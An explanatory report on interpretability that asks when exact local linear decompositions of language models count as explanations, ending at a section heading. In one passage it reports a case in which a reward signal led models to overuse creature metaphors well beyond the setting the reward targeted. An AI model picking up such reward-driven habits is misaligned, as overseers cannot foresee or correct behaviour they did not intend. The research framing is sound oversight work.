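# When does an exact local decomposition of a neural network count as explaining it?

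## What does an overseer want to know when asking why a network did something?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with data and changes the parameters to reduce the error. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every parameter and repeat every step of the arithmetic, and still not understand the model. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that scientists who know all of a network's parameters still cannot easily connect the activity of its units with features that people recognise in the data. The field that tries to understand networks better is called interpretability or explainable AI.

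In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) gave several openly available language models the unfinished sentence "The bridge out of Marin is the" and computed a linear map for each model. The map is a set of matrices that turns the model's input numbers into its output numbers using only multiplication and addition. At 32-bit precision, it matched the model's output to about one part in a million. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, continues the sentence with "most". Its map has one 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for every word of the input, or more than nine million numbers per word. A reader can do the multiplication, get the right output, and still ask why the model chose "most". Golden also has to compute new matrices for each new sentence.

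Whether the equation has failed to explain something depends on what the reader wanted to know. To make this precise, we need to define some terms, first for the network and then for explanations.

### What a language model computes

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the input embedding, which is 3,072 numbers long in Llama 3.2 3B. The table of embeddings is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while the model is in use.

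The embeddings then pass through this model's 28 layers. Each layer has two main parts, an attention block followed by a feed-forward network (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole process as a running total. Each token position has a vector (a list of numbers), and every block computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it.

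Attention carries information from one position to another. For a given position *i*, an attention head compares the vector there with the vectors at the same and all earlier positions. It turns the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to one, and uses them to form a weighted sum:

head output at *i* = Σ *a*<sub>ij</sub> **x**<sub>j</sub> **W**, summed over all positions *j* ≤ *i*

Here **x**<sub>j</sub> is the vector at position *j* and **W** is a weight matrix that is the same for every text. The model computes the attention values *a*<sub>ij</sub> from the input, so they change with the text.

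The feed-forward network handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through an activation function *g*, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without *g* the two matrices would amount to a single one, and the block could do no more than form weighted sums. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Another, Swish, multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself. The Llama models combine Swish with a gate, in which one branch of the computation supplies multipliers for another:

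SwiGLU(**x**) = Swish(**Wx**) ⊗ **Zx**

**W** and **Z** are weight matrices, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a value near zero in the first list blocks almost all of the matching value in the second. Before each block, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size, which keeps training stable.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again. This is next-token prediction, and a chatbot repeats it hundreds of times to produce an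 answer. Golden's map reproduces the vector from which the model computes its logits.

A computation is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and adding two inputs adds their outputs. Attention values, activation functions, gates and normalisation all break this rule, so the model is not linear, even though a linear map can match its output at one input.

### Which "why" is it?

Philosophers use two terms from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans is the set of statements that account for it.

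The explanandum is a sentence and not the event itself, which matters here because many sentences can describe one event in a network. Llama 3.2 3B produced a certain vector of 3,072 numbers. It also ranked "most" above every other token, including "only", which Qwen 3 8B, a model from a different family, ranked first on the same input. An equation that yields the vector to one part in a million directly addresses the sentence about the vector. Someone who asks why Llama ranked "most" above "only" wants a contrastive explanation, and probably a short one. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on psychological research to argue that people generally prefer causes in contrastive form and expect a selection of causes, not the full set.

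Explananda also differ in how much they cover. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguish explaining a particular event from explaining a regularity. An oar looks bent at the waterline because light obeys the law of refraction and part of the oar is under water. Explaining why light obeys that law takes the wave theory of light. With a network, three explananda are easy to confuse: one output on one input, a behaviour that recurs across many inputs, and the network's general disposition, meaning what it would tend to do across all inputs, including those nobody has tried.

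OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which all three come up. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. A single "little goblin" in an answer is an output, and OpenAI remarks that it could be harmless, even charming.

Explaining a model's habit is different from explaining one of its outputs. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Researchers compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This explains the habit well without tracing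 the arithmetic behind any single use of the word, but it doesn't explain why "goblin" appeared in one answer and not in the next under the same setting.

The reward applied only in the Nerdy condition, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. The same tic also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. An overseer given an account of only the Nerdy habit would have had no reason to expect this wider disposition.

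Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that studying behaviour in this way is part of the search for mechanisms, not an alternative to it. They note that the search typically begins with identifying and characterising the phenomenon, and that studying a model's behaviour can reveal phenomena nobody had thought to explain.

### Local or global, exact or approximate

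Accounts of a network also differ in scope and exactness. A local account holds for one input, or for inputs close to it, while a global account is meant to hold for many. An exact account reproduces the output with no error beyond rounding, while an approximate one allows more. The two distinctions are independent, so a local account can be approximate and a global one can be exact.

A toy case keeps them apart. Suppose a machine squares any number from 0 to 5. Given a 3, it returns 9. Each of these formulas is an account of the machine:

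| | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | *y* = 3*x*. Gives 9 at *x* = 3, but 12 instead of 16 at *x* = 4. | *y* = 6*x* − 9. Off by at most 0.01 between 2.9 and 3.1. |
| **Global** | *y* = *x*². Right everywhere. | *y* = 5*x* − 3.125. Off by at most 3.125 anywhere from 0 to 5. |

Golden's map is local and exact, like *y* = 3*x*. It is an exact local decomposition, meaning a sum of contributions (here one per token) that reproduces the output on one input up to rounding. Local, approximate accounts are also common. Beisbart and Räz mention methods that fit a simple model to a network's predictions, often only near one input. A full list of the weights and operations is global and exact. Circuits and features describe working parts of a network and the properties those parts represent. They are global abstractions, which cover many inputs but with some error.

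In this report, "local" and "global" refer to the inputs for which an account holds. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, instead classify methods by what they explain, so a local method explains a single prediction and a global one explains the whole model. The two usages usually agree, but they differ when someone uses a general account to explain one output, as a doctor does when explaining one patient's fever by how infections work.

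Of the four accounts, the global and exact one describes the model completely. Schuster and Boge consider such a description the most faithful explanation, in the sense that it matches the internal steps as well as the outputs, but too complex for anyone to understand. They adopt the philosopher Anders Søgaard's proposal to choose the account that minimises a weighted sum of its discrepancy from the network and its size. Golden's map has almost no discrepancy at its one input but is very large. How much each term should count depends on the purpose. Schuster and Boge expect a researcher debugging a model to want more faithfulness, and a user deciding whether to trust a prediction to want something easier to grasp.

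### Five jobs for an explanation

An overseer is a person or body, such as an on-call engineer, an auditor or a regulator, that must judge, correct or permit the use of an AI system. Yao cites a legal review by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues which found that the law requires explanations only when somebody can act on them. Overseers act in at least five ways, and each requires something different from an explanation.

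1. **Reconstruct one incident.** This takes accuracy about a single case, and an account that holds for no other case may do.
2. **Find a flaw that recurs.** This takes generality, since the account has to pick out what the bad cases have in common.
3. **Predict behaviour on new inputs.** This takes counterfactual reach: the account must give the right answer for inputs that differ from those already seen.
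4. **Choose a repair.** This takes counterfactual reach of another sort, over changes to the network or its training.
5. **Justify permission to deploy.** This takes understanding, because the people who sign off must be able to give reasons and defend them.

In the goblin case, finding the flaw and repairing it were separate jobs. Once OpenAI had traced the habit to a reward signal, it repaired the problem at the source for later models by removing that signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. It had also retired the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI could only patch that model's behavior in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction to the prompt.

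Deciding whether to permit deployment differs from the other jobs because it has to produce a justification. Beisbart and Räz argue that people subject to a machine's decision mostly want the reasons that justify it. Giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about, but not a full explanation of how the system works. Regulators ask for more. Yao reports that the original proposal for the European Union's AI Act required documentation of high-risk systems, including what a system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are. The Act itself already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

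Williams and colleagues think the best way to take a network apart depends on whether the goal is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They doubt that there is a single correct decomposition independent of such goals.

Usefulness for a job is one standard. Another is whether an account explains at all, and here philosophers of science disagree. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, sort the main theories by the relation each one requires between explanans and explanandum. Four views matter for exact local decompositions:

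- On Carl Hempel's covering-law view, to explain something is to deduce it from true statements that include at least one general law, where the deduction really needs the law.
- On the mechanistic view, to explain a phenomenon is to describe the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised.
- On Michael Strevens's kairetic view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents it, to explain an event is to start from everything that causally influenced it and strip away whatever the event did not need in order to follow, until only the difference-makers remain.
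- On the counterfactual view, which owes most to James Woodward, to explain an outcome is to identify factors whose manipulation would change it, and so to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

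## How can a nonlinear network be written as an exact linear map for one input?

Before we can test Golden's map against these four views, we need to know how anyone gets a linear map out of a nonlinear network. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the idea. It computes the absolute value of a number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

At *x* = 3, the first unit receives 3 and passes it on, while the second receives −3 and outputs zero. The result is 3, which is 1 times *x*. The first unit is on and the second is off for every positive *x*, so *y* = 1*x* holds for all of them. For negative *x*, the first unit is off and the second is on, so *y* = −1*x*. The network therefore has two linear pieces, one for each sign of the input. It is not linear as a whole, because its outputs at 3 and −3 add up to 6, while a linear map's would add up to 0.

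### One formula per region

ReLU in effect multiplies each number by 1 or 0. For a whole layer, we can collect these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix **D**. Take a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices **W**<sub>1</sub> and **W**<sub>2</sub>, and bias vectors **b**<sub>1</sub> and **b**<sub>2</sub>, which are constants that the network adds after each multiplication. It computes

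*f*(**x**) = **W**<sub>2</sub>**D**(**W**<sub>1</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>1</sub>) + **b**<sub>2</sub> = (**W**<sub>2</sub>**DW**<sub>1</sub>)**x** + (**W**<sub>2</sub>**Db**<sub>1</sub> + **b**<sub>2</sub>)

**D** depends on the input, but once we know which units are on, the first bracket is a single matrix **A** and the second is a single vector **b**, so *f*(**x**) = **Ax** + **b**. This formula is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Extra layers only add factors to the product. In the |*x*| network at *x* = 3, **W**<sub>1</sub> turns *x* into the pair (*x*, −*x*), **D** keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, and **W**<sub>2</sub> adds the entries, so **A** is 1 and **b** is 0.

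A small change to the input usually leaves every unit in the same state, and then the same **A** and **b** still apply. The inputs that switch on the same units form a region, and a network with one affine formula per region is piecewise linear.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this into OpenBox, a method for explaining classifiers. They wanted interpretations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar interpretations. A full list of regions and formulas is exact because it defines the same function as the network. It is also consistent within each region, where all inputs share one formula.

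Chu and colleagues proved that every region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The first layer's units receive affine functions of the input, so the condition for a unit to be on is a linear inequality. If we hold the states of those units fixed, the next layer's units also receive affine functions of the input, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. A network with *N* hidden units needs at most 2*N* inequalities to define a region. Chu and colleagues use the formula to explain the class that the network assigns, and the inequalities to explain why that formula applies to this input.

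A network with *N* ReLU units has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible combinations of units being on or off, but far fewer may occur. Chu and colleagues found 266 combinations in a small network with 22 hidden units, where more than four million are possible. They also trained two image classifiers with ten hidden units each, so each had 1,024 possible combinations. They found 78 in the classifier that tells ankle boots from bags and 23 in the one that tells coats from pullovers.

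Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that approximates a network locally. On 600 test images from each pair of classes, the OpenBox formulas gave exactly the network's predictions. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, by a large margin for coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. To measure consistency, they compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave both the same weights for about half of the images. In the other cases, the neighbour could lie across a boundary, where a different formula applies.

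The exact weights were sometimes hard to read. For coats and pullovers, the network was more accurate on test images than a plain linear classifier (86.8% against 83.9%), but its weights looked cluttered when drawn as an image. Chu and colleagues then trained another network with its weights constrained to be non-negative and sparse. The collar and breast of a coat were clearly visible in its weights, and it was almost as accurate (86.7%). OpenBox was equally exact for both networks, so the weights became clearer because the network had changed.

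Because each formula holds throughout a region, someone who can only query the network can recover the formula's weights. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* by querying a model with slightly altered inputs and solving the resulting equations. Their method had to allow for inputs arbitrarily close to a region's boundary, because an alteration of any fixed size could move some of them into another region.

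### Networks without bias terms

The matrix **A** is also the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how small changes in the input change the output. Software can compute a Jacobian automatically, without anyone listing which units are on. But the Jacobian leaves out the constant **b**. Consider a network with one bias:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1)

At *x* = 3 the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Both units are on, so the derivative is 2, and the derivative times the input is 6. This differs from the output because it omits the constant −1 in the region's formula, 2*x* − 1.

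Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, got rid of the constant by building ReLU networks with no bias terms in any layer. Then **b** is zero and the output is simply the Jacobian times the input:

**y** = **J**(**x**)**x**

Mohan and colleagues' first reason for removing the biases was that a network trained to remove noise from photographs often fails on images noisier than its training images. In one example, they trained networks on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 (pixel values run from 0 to 255) and tested them at 90. The bias-free network matched the best methods of the time, while the ordinary one did badly. They traced the failure to the constant **b**, which stays small at the noise levels used in training and grows sharply beyond them.

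They also proved that the output of a bias-free ReLU network scales with its input: *f*(α**x**) = α*f*(**x**) for any non-negative α. Scaling by a positive α changes no signs, so the same units stay on. This property, called homogeneity of order one, gives a second way to derive the equation above. If we differentiate both sides with respect to α and then set α to 1, the left side becomes **J**(**x**)**x** and the right side becomes *f*(**x**). This derivation doesn't use regions, so any differentiable function that scales this way equals its own Jacobian times its input, even if it curves everywhere.

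For images, people can look at the resulting matrix. Each row holds the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into an estimate of one clean pixel. Mohan and colleagues found that the rows average over smooth areas, avoid blurring across edges, and spread wider when there is more noise. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same scaling argument to a more modern network design.

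Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, trace the idea further back, to a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues on the "extended data Jacobian matrix". They also report a case in which averaging many exact local maps revealed general relationships. They simulated data in which genes had known effects on a trait, trained a network to predict the trait, and averaged the network's Jacobian over all test points. The average recovered the genes' true additive effects. By averaging over combinations of gene variants, they could also recover how pairs of genes interact. They could check these results because they had simulated the data, but such a check is rarely possible with a language model.

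### One contribution per token

A transformer lacks the scaling property because of its attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions. In 2023, two groups nevertheless split transformer outputs exactly into one contribution per token, plus a remainder for the biases.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, follow each token's share of the computation separately through the layers. Some quantities depend on all the tokens at once, such as the attention values and the standard deviation by which a normalisation step divides. Oh and Schuler take these from the model's ordinary run and apply them to each share. The logits **z** then come out as a sum over the input tokens *k*, plus one term for everything that belongs to no token:

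**z** = Σ **z**<sub>*k*</sub> + **b**

The activation function is not linear and its input mixes all the shares, so Oh and Schuler replace it with its tangent line at the value it received. For example, a Swish unit that receives 2 outputs 1.76. The tangent there has slope 1.09 and intercept −0.42, and 1.09 × 2 − 0.42 is again 1.76. The slope multiplies each token's share, and the intercept is added to **b** along with the model's own biases. The decomposition is exact as long as the activation function has a derivative almost everywhere, as all the common ones do.

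After splitting the output into a contribution from each token, Oh and Schuler subtracted one token's contribution from the logits, recomputed the probabilities, and took the change in the next word's probability as that token's importance. Their regression experiments suggested that the models rely mainly on collocations (words that tend to occur together) and secondarily on grammatical links and on words that refer to the same thing.

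Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, start by treating ReLU as an on-or-off switch. They prove that every vector inside a ReLU transformer is a weighted sum of the input vectors and the bias vectors if we treat attention values and standard deviations as constants. They state that this ignores the input's influence on those constants. One of their test models, RoBERTa, used the smooth activation function GELU. They replaced GELU with ReLU during fine-tuning, so their exact decomposition of RoBERTa describes the altered model.

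Yang and colleagues tested how much ignoring that influence matters. They measured the gradient (how strongly small changes in the input affect the output) along paths through the attention values and standard deviations, and along all other paths. For classifying the sentiment of sentences, the averages were about 0.0006 and 10.35, so the ignored paths had little effect. For translation they were 2.26 and 15.05, so ignoring the first set is harder to justify. Because a gradient covers only small changes, a near-zero gradient does not show that the model would give the same output with a quite different attention pattern.

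The bias term also depends on the input, because the input determines which ReLU units are on and therefore how much of each bias gets through. Yang and colleagues reassigned this input-dependent part of the bias term to the tokens. To test the revised method, they deleted the top-scoring 20% of tokens and measured how much the probability of the predicted label changed. The method scored 57.7 on the sentiment sentences, against 53.3 for the best competing method, which deletes tokens one at a time to see what changes. On translation the two were about equal.

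### Freezing the nonlinear terms

Golden's method leaves no remainder, so it attributes the whole output to the tokens. The later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), starts from the observation that many openly available models have no bias terms in their linear layers, and that each of their nonlinear operations has the form **A**(**x**)**x**, where **A**(**x**) is a matrix that depends on the input **x**. If we fix this matrix at its value for the actual input **x**\*, the operation becomes the linear map **A**(**x**\*)**x**. The fixed matrix **A**(**x**\*) is a frozen term.

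**Normalisation** contains a division, and Golden freezes the divisor:

norm(**x**) = **x** / √var(**x**)  becomes  **x** / √var(**x**\*)

Suppose for simplicity that the step divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8). With the length frozen at 5, the step multiplies every vector by 1/5, whatever that vector's own length.

**Gated activation** gets its nonlinearity from one of its two branches, and Golden freezes that branch:

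SwiGLU(**x**) = Swish(**Wx**) ⊗ **Zx**  becomes  Swish(**Wx**\*) ⊗ **Zx**

A plain Swish unit multiplies its input *x* by the sigmoid of *x*. When *x* is 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, and freezing it at that value turns the unit into multiplication by 0.881. The output is 1.76 without the intercept that Oh and Schuler needed, so the two methods divide up the same output differently. GELU, the activation function in Google's Gemma 3 models, is also *x* times a factor that depends on *x*.

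**Attention** computes its values from queries **Q** and keys **K**, two sets of vectors that are linear functions of the input. It then uses them to weight a third set, **W**<sub>V</sub>**x**. With *d* for the length of a key vector:

softmax(**QK**<sup>T</sup>/√*d*) **W**<sub>V</sub>**x**  becomes  softmax(**Q**\***K**\*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*) **W**<sub>V</sub>**x**

If a head gives one token an attention value of 0.25 and another 0.75, the frozen head multiplies the first token's vector by 0.25**W**<sub>V</sub> and the second's by 0.75**W**<sub>V</sub>, and adds the results.

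Every step is now a matrix multiplication, and a chain of matrix multiplications is itself one matrix. For an input of a single token, Llama 3.2 3B with its 28 layers reduces to

**J**<sup>+</sup> = (**I** + **F**<sub>28</sub>)(**I** + **A**<sub>28</sub>) ⋯ (**I** + **F**<sub>1</sub>)(**I** + **A**<sub>1</sub>)

apart from one more frozen normalisation at the end. Each **A** is a frozen attention block and each **F** a frozen feed-forward network, together with their normalisation steps. The identity matrix **I**, which leaves a vector unchanged, is there because every block adds its result to the running total. With more tokens, attention also carries vectors from one position to another, and the matrix for a token has to collect every route from that token to the last position.

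In practice Golden leaves this bookkeeping to software. PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, can differentiate a program automatically. Its *detach* instruction makes it treat a value as a constant while differentiating. Golden detaches the frozen terms and changes nothing else, so the model still produces the same output. The Jacobian that PyTorch then returns is the detached Jacobian **J**<sup>+</sup>, with one matrix for each input token *i*, and

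**y**\* = Σ **J**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>(**x**\*) **x**<sub>*i*</sub>\*

Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole input. Golden shows this with Llama 3.2 3B, starting from only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Over three predictions, that token kept the same embedding, but its matrix was different each time. We therefore can't read a token's term in the sum as the effect of that token alone, because the other tokens help set its matrix through the frozen terms.

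### How closely the map matches

In the first version of the paper, Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to about four bits per weight. The relative error was about 10<sup>−6</sup> with 32-bit numbers and about 10<sup>−3</sup> with 16-bit numbers. In the later version, the largest model was Qwen 3 14B, and the calculations used double precision (64-bit numbers). The reconstruction matched the output to within 10<sup>−13</sup>, and the error relative to the output was around 10<sup>−14</sup>.

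The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, which is good evidence that the map is complete. Numbers of 16, 32 and 64 bits carry roughly three, seven and sixteen significant digits, and the error falls with each increase. If the map left out part of the computation, the error would level off at the size of the missing part.

Golden also multiplied the input by the ordinary Jacobian of the same models, and the result was far from the output. The frozen examples show why. A normalisation step gives the same result for **x** and for 2**x**, so its ordinary derivative in the direction of **x** is zero. Multiplying the vector (3, 4) by the ordinary Jacobian gives (0, 0), while the frozen version gives the correct (0.6, 0.8). For a Swish unit at 2, the ordinary derivative is 1.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

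*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits the ordinary Jacobian of attention into a transport term and a gating term. By the product rule, a small change to a token's vector changes both what attention carries forward from that token (transport) and how much attention each token receives (gating). Freezing the attention weights keeps the transport term and removes the gating term. The detached Jacobian therefore reproduces the output by leaving out some of the ways the input affects that output.

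### What the matrices contain

Golden summarises each of these huge matrices with a singular value decomposition. This standard technique rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple steps:

**J**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>**x**<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ *s*<sub>*k*</sub>(**v**<sub>*k*</sub> · **x**<sub>*i*</sub>)**u**<sub>*k*</sub>

In each step, the product **v**<sub>*k*</sub> · **x**<sub>*i*</sub> measures how much of the direction **v**<sub>*k*</sub> the token's embedding contains. The step then adds the direction **u**<sub>*k*</sub> to the output, scaled by this product and by the singular value *s*<sub>*k*</sub>.

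A few steps dominate, which Golden measures with the stable rank, the sum of all the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. The stable rank is 1 if only one step contributes, and it could reach 3,072 for the matrices of Llama 3.2 3B. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. At 1.01, all the other squared singular values add up to 1% of the largest. Qwen's matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks than Llama's.

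Golden then turns the directions into words by finding the input embeddings closest to each **v** and multiplying each **u** by the matrix that the model uses to score its vocabulary. The test sentence about the bridge mentions Marin, a county across the Golden Gate Bridge from San Francisco. For Llama 3.2 3B, the input directions gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear connection to the sentence. The output directions gave "most", which was the model's prediction, and "first".

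Golden also decoded the matrices up to each intermediate layer. The early layers gave nothing intelligible. In Llama 3.1 8B, which continues the sentence with "Golden", words such as "bridge", "toll" and "exit" appeared first, followed by San Francisco place names such as "Oakland". In Qwen 3, which continues with "only", the list for the first token at layer 25 began "largest", "most", "first" and "longest". By layer 33, "only" topped the list. Other directions at that layer gave "span" and "deck", as well as "Kuwait", "Edmonton" and "Tulsa". Golden reads the place names as places with notable bridges, which is possible but can't be confirmed from a list of words.

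Across the 100 phrases, Llama and Qwen often had similar words in their strongest output direction. For "To see", both gave "the", "a" and "what". Golden counts 21 phrases where both models produced common, grammatically likely continuations like these.

The word lists are less exact than the map. The fourteen-digit match holds for the full matrices, while the lists come from only their strongest few directions, each represented by a handful of nearby tokens. A low stable rank means that these directions make up most of the matrix. It does not guarantee that they correctly order two words with close scores, such as "most" and "only", because a small difference in the output vector can reverse their order.

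Computing the full matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B. For longer inputs, Golden used an approximate method that finds only the strongest directions, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. It handled up to 100 tokens with 16 directions per token on Gemma 3 4B, and a little over 400 tokens with one direction per token. A chatbot's answer needs a new map for every token it adds, so at 10 seconds per map, a 500-token answer would take about 83 minutes, even if the time per map did not increase with the length of the text.

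### Why the map holds at only one point

Golden's first version described the models as "locally linear", while the later one describes them as "pointwise" linear. The new term is better because it distinguishes them from the |*x*| network. Freezing a ReLU unit at *x* = 3 fixes its multiplier at 1, which is the correct value for every positive input. A Swish unit's multiplier changes with any change to the input, however small. It is 0.881 at an input of 2, 0.891 at 2.1, and 0.953 at 3. The frozen formula 0.881*x* therefore gives 1.85 at 2.1, where the unit's real output is 1.87.

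At its own point, the frozen line has a slope of 0.881 and the Swish curve has a slope of 1.09, so the line crosses the curve instead of being tangent to it. Attention values and normalisation factors also vary continuously with the input, so **J**<sup>+</sup>(**x**\*) does not stay exact in any region around **x**\*, however small.

Two methods that worked for piecewise linear networks therefore can't be used here. Cong and colleagues could recover a region's weights just by querying the network at nearby inputs. Nearby queries to a language model show how its output changes, which the ordinary Jacobian describes but the detached Jacobian doesn't. Chu and colleagues could also explain why a formula applies by giving the inequalities that bound its region. The detached Jacobian has no region, so explaining why it applies would require explaining how the input produced every frozen number,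 including all the attention values.

Several papers from 2026 use the ordinary Jacobian, which describes small changes correctly but does not reproduce the output. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses each layer's Jacobian as an approximation for steering a model's behaviour. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a given layer's Jacobians were partly aligned across different prompts and had similar distributions of singular values.

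The Jacobian lens replaces the many local matrices with their average, and uses that one matrix for all inputs to translate a model's intermediate vectors into words. It comes from interpretability research that the AI company Anthropic summarised in July 2026, in *A global workspace in language models*. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average can have singular values and directions very different from those of any individual Jacobian. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested the exact Jacobian at each point in place of the average, on Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models. It identifies one likely disadvantage of the exact version, which is that a Jacobian at a single point reflects the particular context as well as the network's weights, and the context is noise for a method meant to find general meanings.

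## Is there only one exact decomposition of a given output?

Golden's frozen multiplier and Oh and Schuler's tangent line both reproduce the output of a Swish unit exactly, but they divide that output up differently. A unit that multiplies two numbers shows how much freedom exactness leaves. Take

*y* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3, so *y* = 6. A linear map for this unit is a row of two numbers (*a*, *b*), and it is exact if 2*a* + 3*b* = 6. If we freeze *x*<sub>1</sub> at 2, the unit becomes 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. The row is then (0, 2), and all the credit for the output goes to *x*<sub>2</sub>. If we freeze *x*<sub>2</sub> at 3 instead, the row is (3, 0) and all the credit goes to *x*<sub>1</sub>. The average of the two rows, (1.5, 1), is also exact and credits each factor with 3. So is (−3, 4), which credits *x*<sub>1</sub> with −6 and *x*<sub>2</sub>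 with 12.

The ordinary gradient is (3, 2). Its dot product with the input is 12, twice the output, because each term measures the effect of one factor with the other at its full value.

Llama's feed-forward blocks contain a product of this kind, Swish(**Wx**) ⊗ **Zx**. Golden freezes Swish(**Wx**) and lets **Zx** vary. But Swish(**Wx**) is itself **Wx** times a sigmoid, so we could equally freeze the sigmoid and **Zx**, and let **Wx** vary:

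sigmoid(**Wx**\*) ⊗ **Zx**\* ⊗ **Wx**

This alternative uses a different matrix but reproduces the block's output just as exactly, and it can change which tokens the output is attributed to. Suppose one token contributes only to **Wx** and another only to **Zx**. Golden's version attributes the whole product to the second token, while the alternative attributes it to the first.

### A matrix that fits any network

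We don't even need the network to make an exact map. For any nonzero input **x** and any output **y**, take the matrix

**M** = **yx**<sup>T</sup> / |**x**|<sup>2</sup>

Since **x**<sup>T</sup>**x** is |**x**|<sup>2</sup>, multiplying **M** by **x** gives exactly **y**. For the product unit, **M** is the row (0.92, 1.38), so *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes 1.85 and *x*<sub>2</sub> contributes 4.15 under this decomposition. The formula also works if **y** is a list of random numbers. It uses only one input and one output, and no other information about the network. Trivial derivations can similarly satisfy the formal conditions of Hempel's model.

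Exactness requires only that each row of the map satisfy one equation, so many different maps give the same output. For an eight-token input to Llama 3.2 3B, each row has 24,576 entries.

The arbitrary matrix **M** has a stable rank of exactly 1, and Golden's matrices for first tokens come close to that. **M** also decodes into sensible words. Its block for the token "bridge" has that token's embedding as its input direction and the model's output vector as its output direction, so the decoded words would be "bridge" and "most". A low stable rank and a sensible first word are therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network. The weaker directions, which gave "span" and "deck" in Qwen 3, are better evidence, because **M** has none.

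A defender of exact decompositions can reply that nobody proposes to use **M**. Golden computes the matrices from the model's actual weights, using the same method for every input and never using the final output. The matrices must also reproduce the intermediate steps correctly, and Golden reports that the frozen attention and feed-forward blocks accurately reproduce their own outputs in every layer.

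The reply is correct about **M**. Three machines that compute 3*x*<sub>1</sub>, 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, and *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> all return 6 at (2, 3), and **M** is the same for all three. A map built from each machine's own operations contains information about the machine, since it is (3, 0) for the first and (0, 2) for the second. But the third machine's operations allow either row. If we choose (0, 2), the third machine gets the same map as the second, and the map no longer shows that the 2 came from the input.

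### Scores that must add up

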